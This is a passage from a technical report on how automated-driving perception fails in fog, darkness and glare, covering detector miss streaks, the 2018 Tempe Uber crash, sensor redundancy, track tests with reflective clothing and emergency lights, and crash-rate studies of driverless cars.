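The distortions also differ from bad weather. Lowering the contrast of a whole photograph resembles a misted windscreen more than fog, and added noise resembles a camera image taken in the dark. None of the laboratory distortions reproduces the veil of light around an oncoming headlamp, and LAION-C's mosaics and stickers have no counterpart on a road. These distortions test whether a network copes with something new, but they can't show which pedestrians it will miss in fog.

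If the κ of 0 to 0.4 from LAION-C did apply to a driver and a network that each miss 10% of pedestrians, the two would miss the same 1 to about 5 pedestrians in every 100. Even 5 would be a clear improvement on the 10 that either would miss alone. But real roads mix conditions, which makes shared misses more common than one would expect from the overall miss rates.

Suppose half of 1,000 pedestrians appear in clear air, where the driver and the network each miss 1%, and half in dense fog, where each misses 50%, with independent errors within each condition. The driver and the network will miss the same 125 or so pedestrians, nearly all of them in fog. Each misses 25.5% overall, so they would share only about 65 misses if their errors were independent across all 1,000 pedestrians. κ is therefore 0.32 overall, although it is 0 within each condition. The 2021 benchmark removes this effect by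 calculating κ separately at each strength of distortion before averaging. The effect remains on the road, where the driver and the camera are in the same fog.

The nearest comparison on road images is *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), which established a human baseline on Caltech-USA, a standard set of street images. At a recall of about 95%, the best detectors of the time made ten times as many errors as the human baseline. Detectors have improved a great deal since then. The figure also compares only the number of errors, so it doesn't show whether people and detectors failed on the same pedestrians.

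No published study seems to have shown people and networks the same foggy or night-time driving scenes and compared their misses one by one, though one may exist. Some suitable images are already available. The Swiss images on which Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors contain 829 labelled people at night, close to the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, but only 238 in fog. A fog study would need several times as many labelled people, preferably in moving scenes as well as stills, with the visibility recorded.

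## How missed detections become collisions

If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the car can still brake in time. A collision usually requires many misses in a row, or a fault in the software that turns detections into a decision to brake.

### Tracking

A program called a tracker runs between the detector and the brakes. It links detections from successive frames into objects, each with a position, speed and heading. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be, pairs the prediction with a nearby detection, and uses that detection to correct its estimates. Suppose a car at 36 km/h approaches a standing pedestrian and records ten frames a second. The detector places the pedestrian at 50, 49 and 48 metres, then misses them in the fourth frame, so the tracker uses its prediction of 47 metres. In the fifth frame, the detector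 finds the pedestrian at 46 metres, as predicted. The car keeps slowing down throughout.

*Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls such a brief miss "detector flicker". Its tracker keeps an object through at most two misses in a row, and only if the detector was recently confident about it. A higher limit would cover longer gaps, but the tracker's predictions become less accurate as a gap goes on. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, a tracker that assumes constant speed will place it 2.4 metres too far ahead after 0.9 seconds and overestimate its speed by 19 km/h. A higher limit also keeps false alarms for longer, so the car using the tracker may go on braking for an object that was never there.

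Tracking helps much less with an object that the detector has not yet found. To filter out false alarms, many trackers ignore a new object until the detector has found it several times. If the rule is three frames in a row and the detector finds the object in 90% of frames, confirmation takes 3.7 frames on average. If fog cuts the detection rate to 40%, confirmation takes 24 frames on average. At ten frames a second and 80 km/h, the car travels more than 50 metres in that time.

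### Independent misses and lasting ones

If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Suppose a second detector never detects 5% of objects, for a lasting reason such as a dark coat against a dark hedge in fog, and misses each of the others in about 5% of frames. It also misses 10% overall, but its probability of ten misses in a row is about 5%, or 500 million times higher. A test that reports only the share of missed frames can't distinguish the two detectors.

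Waiting for another frame also helps less than it seems. In this example, half of the objects missed in one frame are of the invisible kind, as are 95% of those missed twice in a row. Fog rarely hides an object permanently, because contrast returns as the car gets closer, but the detector may find it too late for the car to stop.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated the crash risk for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. Their system ran at ten frames a second, and its tracker lost an object after nine missed frames in a row. They calculated that a crash became unavoidable if braking then stopped for about five more frames, so a crash required at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. On real lidar data, their detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. After allowing for sampling error and assuming that misses were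 independent, they estimated that 14 or more misses would occur in at most about one approach in 10,000.

Assuming that successive misses are independent is reasonable for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, such cars would add ten times as much risk as the calculated limit.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the same method to a camera detector but assumed that every missed stopped car leads to a crash. They estimated 5.1 crashes per 10,000 frames of driving, compared with 2.2 per 10 million, a difference of about 2,300 times. The camera detector's higher miss rate explains a factor of only about three, and the rest comes from ignoring the tracker. The true risk presumably lies between the two estimates, and finding it would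 require data on how long misses last.

Simulations support the emphasis on the duration of missed detections. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car following another had fewer collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds at highway speed, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the system detected the car again, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

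### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo had cameras, lidar and radar, and its automated driving system was in control. The road was dry and had street lighting. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

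| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
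| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that the pedestrian was moving sideways across the road. Instead, the system treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still, and once the label had lasted long enough, it predicted that she would follow the left lane. According to NTSB, the system never labelled her as a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

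The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could build up by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before the crash, it was about 46 metres from the point of impact, so a correct prediction even then would have left just enough room to stop.

When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision. The car hit her at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

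Two other safeguards did not help. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been streaming a television show and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them, and the car hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

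After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the sensors had detected the pedestrian by then.

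### Sight distance and speed

In Tempe the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, and the software wasted the time. In fog there may be too little time to begin with. A driver or a machine that needs t seconds to react and then brakes at a m/s² from a speed of v metres per second needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance d at which it detects an obstacle:

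v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With braking at 6 m/s², the limits are:

| Detection distance | Reaction time 1.5 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 60 m | 70 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 100 m | 96 km/h | 118 km/h |

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is reasonable for an alert driver, and 0.3 seconds for an automated system. If an obstacle is detected 60 metres ahead, the faster reaction lets a car travel about 20 km/h faster and still stop in time. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance drops to 60 km/h for the driver and 75 km/h for the automated system.

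The machine has this advantage only if it detects the obstacle about as early as the driver would. At 70 km/h, a car travels 23 metres during the 1.2-second difference between the two reaction times. A machine that detects the obstacle at 37 metres therefore stops in the same place as a driver who saw it at 60 metres, and one that detects it later stops farther on than the driver. If the machine drives at 90 km/h because it reacts faster, and its detector does not detect a pedestrian until they are 30 metres away, it will hit them at about 68 km/h.

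Fog can delay detection enough to cancel the machine's advantage in reaction time. In *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), a system with a standard lidar in clear air detected a vehicle approaching from the right about 5.8 seconds before it arrived. Light fog cut this by 1.3 seconds, to around 4.5. Adjusting the lidar's range to match where the driver was looking restored the clear-air timing in light fog, but raising its resolution did not help. Software delays have the same effect as a slow reaction. A one-second suppression like Uber's would raise the machine's reaction time from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds and lower the highest speed at which it could stop within 60 metres from 90 to about 73 km/h, close to the driver's.

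### Redundant sensors

If one sensor can't see an obstacle, another might. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that checking for missed objects requires a redundant source of sensor data. Suppose two sensors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. But if a share c of each sensor's misses has a common cause that affects both sensors, and each misses a share q of all objects, the probability that both miss is

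P = c·q + ((1 − c)·q)²

With q = 0.001 and c = 0.1, P is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if misses were independent. Nearly all of that probability comes from the sensors failing together for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Adding a third sensor that is vulnerable to the same cause would hardly change P, whereas it would reduce P to one in a billion if misses were independent.

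The calculation also assumes that the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, so it brakes for each sensor's false alarms. If it brakes only when both detect something, it has far fewer false alarms but misses almost two objects in 1,000, more than either sensor would miss alone.

Fog can make cameras and lidar fail together, but it barely affects radar. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data unchanged when they added fog to their simulated dataset, because any simulated effect would have been an artefact. The review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a method that compares lidar and radar points and relies on radar when they stop overlapping. In dense smoke, systems that used only lidar badly lost track of their own position, and those that also used radar did better.

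Software can also be a shared point of failure. Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, but all of them fed one tracking program. When that program discarded the pedestrian's past positions, it discarded them for every sensor. More sensors would not have fixed this, but an independent braking system might have, which is why the decision to switch off Volvo's system mattered so much.

### Camera, lidar and radar in real fog

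The best comparisons of sensors in real fog use K-Radar, a driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings from clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained one network that accepts any combination of the three. These are its average precision scores for ordinary cars in fog, with a looser and a stricter requirement for how far the predicted box must overlap the true one:

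| Sensors | 30% overlap | 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 84.4 | 59.5 |
| Lidar | 92.9 | 67.8 |
| Camera and radar | 84.6 | 66.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 93.4 | 79.4 |
| Lidar and radar | 95.5 | 81.4 |
| All three | 93.7 | 81.5 |

Adding radar to lidar raised the stricter score by 13.6 points, so the combination located cars more accurately than either sensor alone. Adding the camera as well made almost no difference. Lidar also beat radar in fog, even though fog strongly weakens its echoes. The fog was probably not dense enough to blind the lidar, and the test covered only the first 72 metres of road. In heavy snow, radar scored slightly higher than lidar at the looser setting (56.5 against 54.5), and the two together scored 65.4.

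The scores in fog are higher than those in clear weather, where lidar and radar together scored 77.7 at the looser setting. Fog can't have made the cars that much easier to detect, so the foggy scenes must have been simpler. The scores can still be used to compare the sensors in fog, but not to measure how much fog reduced their performance.

The test is also unfair to cameras. Paek and Kong trained the camera part of their network only on clear and overcast scenes, and they report no score for the camera alone in fog. Even in clear weather, the camera alone scored only 14.9, because a single camera has to infer distance. Commercial camera systems use several cameras, successive frames and far more training data, so these results are weak evidence of how well those systems work.

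Adding a camera can make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, again on K-Radar. In scenes where snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image, one detector's score for locating cars in a top-down view fell from 38.8 to 25.4. The network had combined useless camera features with good ones from the other sensors.

Park and colleagues then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the image was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to reduce the influence of unreliable parts by up to 80%. This brought the score back to 38.4, about the same as without a camera. Where the camera image still showed something, adding it with this weighting often improved the score. In fog, the better detector scored 73.2 for locating cars in three dimensions with lidar and radar alone, 68.6 with an unweighted camera trained jointly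 with them, and 79.3 with the weighted camera.

Both papers report precision averaged over many cars but not how often two sensors missed the same car, so c in the formula above remains unknown for real fog.

### The case for cameras alone

Some developers, most prominently Tesla, use only cameras. One argument for this is that people drive with their eyes and engineers design roads for human sight. Lane markings, signs and brake lights carry information in colour and shape, which a camera can record and a lidar mostly can't. Danny Atsmon, who ran the simulation company Cognata, pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* that a lidar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

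This is a good reason to have cameras, but not to leave out other sensors. The same article shows image-recognition software mistaking pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists, an error that lidar could correct because the pictures are flat. Human driving is also a low standard in fog, where drivers misjudge distances and often go too fast for what they can see.

Another argument is that extra sensors create conflicts. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which reading to use, and a wrong choice causes either a crash or needless hard braking. Park and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since a badly combined sensor made detection worse, but the results also show that the network can learn to weight the sensors by their reliability. A car with only cameras also lacks the warning that a disagreement between sensors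 provides.

Cost is probably the strongest argument for cameras. They are cheap, so manufacturers can fit them to millions of ordinary cars, and a slightly worse system in many cars might prevent more crashes than a better one in a few. Lidar and radar prices can fall, though, which would weaken this argument.

A camera-only car could also compensate for fog by slowing down. If its cameras detect obstacles at 50 metres, it can stop in time from about 82 km/h, by the formula above with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With other sensors that detect them at 100 metres, it could drive at 118 km/h. On this view, the extra sensors mainly allow higher speeds, and cameras are safe enough as long as the car correctly estimates how far away they can detect obstacles. The argument therefore depends on degradation detection, which is under investigation in Tesla's cars.

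More sensors don't guarantee safety either. MIT Technology Review describes a fatal crash in which a Tesla with both a camera and radar failed to distinguish a truck trailer from a bright sky. Critics at the time said lidar would have helped because it works well in glare.

### Errors shared across a fleet

When thousands of cars run the same network, they also share its faults. The NTSB found that all of Uber's Volvo test cars used the same software as the one that crashed in Tempe, so any of them would probably have relabelled the same pedestrian similarly. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which shows how long a shared fault can stay hidden if the scene that triggers it is rare.

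Drivers' mistakes vary more than a network's, and this changes the risk even when the average number of crashes is the same. Suppose an unusual scene occurs 100 times a year. If 100 different drivers each have an independent 5% chance of crashing in it, there will be about five crashes a year, and almost never more than a dozen. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that a network has a flaw that makes it crash in this scene every time. The expected number is still five, but the likely outcomes are no crashes or 100.

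Real fleets and drivers are less extreme than this. A network may miss an object on one trip and detect it on the next because of small differences in light, angle and distance. Drivers also share some errors, since fog makes the car ahead look farther away to many of them. But a line of identical cars could still fare worse in a motorway fog bank than a mixed line, because the identical cars might all miss the same stopped lorry.

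The same uniformity makes errors easier to correct, as Waymo's fleet-wide restrictions after the San Antonio flood showed. In Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, argues that developers who find an error in an automated car can correct it in every car with a software update. Uber's change to its tracker, for example, removed the cause of the lost history for all objects, not only for people pushing bicycles.

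Templeton admits that this works less well for missed detections. They can have many different causes, so learning about one usually reveals little about the others. Retraining a network on the scene it failed in may fix the error only in that scene. Updates can't remove some difficulties, such as seeing through fog. Retraining also changes how the network responds to other images, so an update that removes one miss can introduce another in every car that installs it.

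Corrections made by one company also tend not to reach others. American guidance in 2016 asked manufacturers to share sensor data from significant incidents, but the 2017 version dropped the request, according to Templeton. Companies were reluctant to give away test data that was expensive to collect. Engineers at a second company may therefore not find out about a mistake until their own cars make it too.

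## Track tests and crash records in poor visibility

Road workers wear retroreflective strips because the material reflects a headlamp's light straight back towards the car, so the driver sees a bright band. Strips on the arms and legs also show the limbs moving, so drivers quickly recognise a person walking. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes track tests in which two of three cars didn't brake at all for a dummy wearing such strips.

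### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed their path. It used three levels of lighting on the crossing: none, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The table shows how much automatic emergency braking reduced the speed of the Honda and the Mazda on average, with low beams on:

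| Car and lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Black clothing with strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black, but did not slow at all when the same clothing had strips on it. The strips therefore made the system miss a dummy that it had otherwise detected.

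IIHS doesn't know why, but its researcher David Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confounded the sensors. Perhaps the strips were so much brighter than the cloth that the camera recorded only a few separate moving bars, which didn't look like the pedestrians in the training images. A driver who sees the same bars infers that a person is wearing them.

The Subaru stopped short of the dummy in all but one run. In that run, with strips at 10 lux, it still slowed by more than 80%. The clothing therefore doesn't make every system fail. The test included no human drivers, so it doesn't measure how much earlier a person would have noticed the strips.

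The American Automobile Association (AAA) ran similar tests with four other cars. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports how often each car avoided a dummy that walked across its path at night. The cars travelled at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting. AAA had run the same test in 2019 on older versions of these models.

| Car | 2019, ordinary clothing | 2025, ordinary clothing | 2025, high-visibility clothing |
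|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The rise from 0% to 60% is too large to be chance. The effect of clothing is much less certain. The totals barely differ, and a change of two runs in five for the Honda or the Chevrolet could easily be chance. But the Honda didn't warn or brake in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, which fits the IIHS result for another Honda. In daylight, the clothing didn't worsen the results of any of the four cars.

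The Tesla did slightly worse by day than at night. When the dummy wore ordinary clothing in daylight, the car warned the driver in all five runs but never braked automatically. AAA's drivers released the accelerator after each warning, as an alert driver might. The electric motor then slowed the car enough to miss the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs, but in the other two the car hit it at about 26 km/h.

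Both organisations tested at 40 km/h. A car braking at 1 g stops in about 6 metres from that speed but needs 25 metres from 80 km/h, so a system that passes these tests may still detect a pedestrian too late on a faster road. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crash rates by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. About 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to preliminary figures that AAA cites. The newer systems may do better, but crash data will have to confirm it.

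### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency lights are also meant for human eyes. *Responses to Flashing Warning Lights and Colors of Service Vehicles* reviews earlier work reporting that the lights' colour and flash rate affect whether drivers think a roadside vehicle is responding to an emergency. In a camera, the same flashes can repeatedly cause lens flare.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how flashing emergency lights affect object detectors, after sixteen documented crashes of Teslas into parked emergency vehicles with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. The researchers used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashing lights, which were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. The four detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling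 below 0.4 at times in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, the confidence of the detector SSD fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

Feldman and colleagues found that the flare changes the distribution of bright and dark pixels across the car with each flash. The problem arose with various driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark, and adding a tracker didn't solve it. The Tesla camera records 36 frames a second, so if a flash hid a car for a quarter of a second, the camera would miss it in nine frames in a row. A tracker that tolerates only two misses would drop the car at every flash.

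Existing methods for removing flare made the images look better, but they didn't improve detection much and were too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues trained a detector on emergency vehicles and combined it with the original one, which raised average confidence by 0.20 for two detector types. That suggests missing training data caused some of the problem.

These results don't explain the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used cameras from seven driver-assistance systems but ran publicly available detectors on the recordings, because they had no access to Tesla's detectors. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes. NHTSA told the researchers it was aware of some systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights, but didn't name any.

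Emergency lights can dazzle people too. In Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, the computer scientist Earlence Fernandes, who wasn't involved in the work, compares the effect on the camera to flashers temporarily blinding a person. But a dazzled driver can usually still tell from the flashes that an emergency vehicle is ahead.

### The 2024 case-control study

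Track tests can reveal a weakness, but they can't show how often it causes crashes in traffic. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, looked for such weaknesses in crash records. They collected records of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (1,099) or driver assistance (1,001), and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles.

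The main results come from a much smaller sample. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 Californian crashes of cars with automated driving systems to five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at or near the same place, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. A statistical model comparing the two groups gave odds ratios of 5.25 for dawn or dusk, 1.99 for turning and 0.335 for rain.

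The paper's summary says that accidents involving automated systems "occur more frequently" at dawn and dusk, by a factor of 5.25. The study can't establish that, because every case and every control is a crash. The odds of dusk among a group's crashes are its crashes at dusk divided by its crashes at other times. Each of those counts is a crash rate multiplied by a distance driven. Without adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio is therefore

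OR = (R_dusk/R_other) · (M_automated/M_human)

R is the automated cars' crash rate per mile divided by the human rate, and M is a group's mileage at dusk divided by its mileage at other times. Suppose R is 0.5 at dusk and 0.2 at other times, and M is the same for both groups. The odds ratio is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, even though the automated cars crash less often per mile than people at both times.

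Differences in how much driving is done in rain could also produce a low odds ratio. Suppose automated cars are as safe in rain as elsewhere, relative to human drivers, but the share of their driving done in rain is only a third of the share for human drivers. The odds ratio for rain would then be about 0.33, almost exactly what the study found. This could happen if a company kept its test cars off the road in heavy rain, even if their sensors gave them no advantage. Abdel-Aty and Ding instead credit radar and other sensors, and say that people may see only about 10 metres in similar conditions.

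The raw shares of crashes don't support the dawn and dusk result either. Of all 2,100 automated or assisted crashes, 3.5% happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human crashes. The supplementary tables of Abdel-Aty and Ding also give shares for the 548 matched crashes, from which one can calculate a simple odds ratio:

| Condition | Share of 548 automated crashes | Share of all human crashes | Odds ratio from these shares | Odds ratio from the model (95% interval) |
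|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 (2.55 to 10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 (1.42 to 2.78) |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.335 (0.195 to 0.577) |
| Fog | 0.9% | 0.3% | 2.8 | Not in the model |

For dawn and dusk, the model changed the ratio from about a half to 5.25, based on about 14 automated crashes. Matching can legitimately change a ratio, because the matched human crashes may differ from human crashes in general. But for matching alone to produce 5.25, only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human crashes could have happened at dawn or dusk. That is 0.5%, about a tenth of the share in the full human data. Matching by time of day should also have made the light similar within each group, since the hours of dawn and dusk shift only with the season.

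Adjustment for other variables may explain part of the reversal. The model adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which are results of the crash, and this can distort the estimates for the conditions that led to it. The 95% interval accounts for random error but not for these problems, so the estimate of 5.25 is weak evidence that automated cars have trouble at dawn and dusk.

It is also unclear whether a person or the automation was driving in some of the 548 crashes. In the study's wider data, a person was driving in 72% of the crashes in which an automated car hit another vehicle from behind. Abdel-Aty and Ding describe selecting matched crashes by state, place and road type, but not by whether the automation was on. They list the difficulty of identifying the active system as a limitation.

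The fog figure is based on five crashes. If the share of crashes in fog were the same as for human drivers, there would have been about two. The difference could be an early sign of a problem, or it could be due to chance or to companies doing much of their testing in San Francisco, which is foggy.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the study's data but said that its statistical approach "blurs the specific problems" and that the paper doesn't describe the driving systems in detail.

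Abdel-Aty and Ding call a direct comparison of automated cars and human drivers "not viable", and their mileage figures show why. In California in 2022, automated cars had 150 reported crashes in 6 million miles, or 25 per million miles. Human drivers had 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million. (The supplement gives 0.05, a tenth of what its own counts yield.) The apparent 47-fold difference arises largely because the human total includes only crashes that injured or killed someone, while California requires automated-car companies to report crashes that cause any amount of damage.

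### Types of crash

A later study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), avoids some of these problems by restricting both driverless and human crashes to more serious ones. It compared 576 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. Because the companies' reports include many trivial contacts, Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a crash serious enough to report and accepted only differences that held under all of them.

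Crashes in which one car turned across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A language model sorted the written crash reports into types, and it agreed with the coded data 74% of the time. Jang found that the model's errors worked against the single-vehicle result, but couldn't rule them out as thoroughly as an explanation for the turning result.

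The turning result seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 1.99. But Jang points out that the earlier study pooled all kinds of turns and matched crashes on their conditions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both studies describe the mix of crashes, so they can't show which group crashes more often per mile.

Jang also found that for every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle struck a driverless car, there were about 12 in which a driverless car struck another vehicle (95% interval 5 to 23). Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead would be the striking car, so the low ratio is encouraging for perception, at least in the conditions in which the fleets drive. The ratio exaggerates the advantage if driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them.

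### Crashes per mile

The federal order that makes companies report crashes doesn't make them report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that, to their knowledge, only Waymo has published both its mileage and its crash data. They all work for Waymo, but IIHS describes the same gap. The crash rates per mile therefore cover only Waymo.

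The newest study from outside Waymo is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes from the 2021 to 2024 crash reports, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 59 to 75%, accounting only for random variation in the 64 crashes.

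The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Austin had 4% more, but on little mileage. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. They counted only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed across all companies. But Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes, instead of 64, to eliminate the overall difference.

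Waymo publishes newer figures of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It plots 95% intervals on charts. The approximate intervals in this table treat the human benchmark as exact and allow only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
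| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark.

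Empty cars also make the results look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that this explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share that caused injuries. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the airbag figures. Pedestrian injuries, which don't depend on passengers either, fell by 93%.

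These results do not prove that Waymo's cars see better than people, because the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A fleet without these problems could have a lower crash rate even if it detected pedestrians slightly later than an alert driver does. The rates also cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on motorways for a comparison.

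### Fog, rain and darkness in the rates

Neither Waymo nor IIHS reports separate crash rates for fog, rain or darkness. Waymo (2023) wrote that meaningful comparisons between automated systems have to account for weather and hours of operation. Its current figures account for these only indirectly, by using human crashes from the same areas. Waymo's research found that human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the figures don't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

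*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats rates per mile as stronger evidence than crash reports alone, but warns that their validity depends on matching operating conditions. Waymo has probably driven enough miles at night for such a comparison. If a quarter of its driving was at night, that would be 68 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 250 injury crashes at the average benchmark rate. But the comparison lacks a figure for how far people drive at night on the same streets.

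Crash rates in fog are harder to compare. If 0.5% of Waymo's miles were in fog, that would be 1.4 million miles. Human drivers, at their average rate, would have about five injury crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo had only one, that would not be enough to show a reliable difference.

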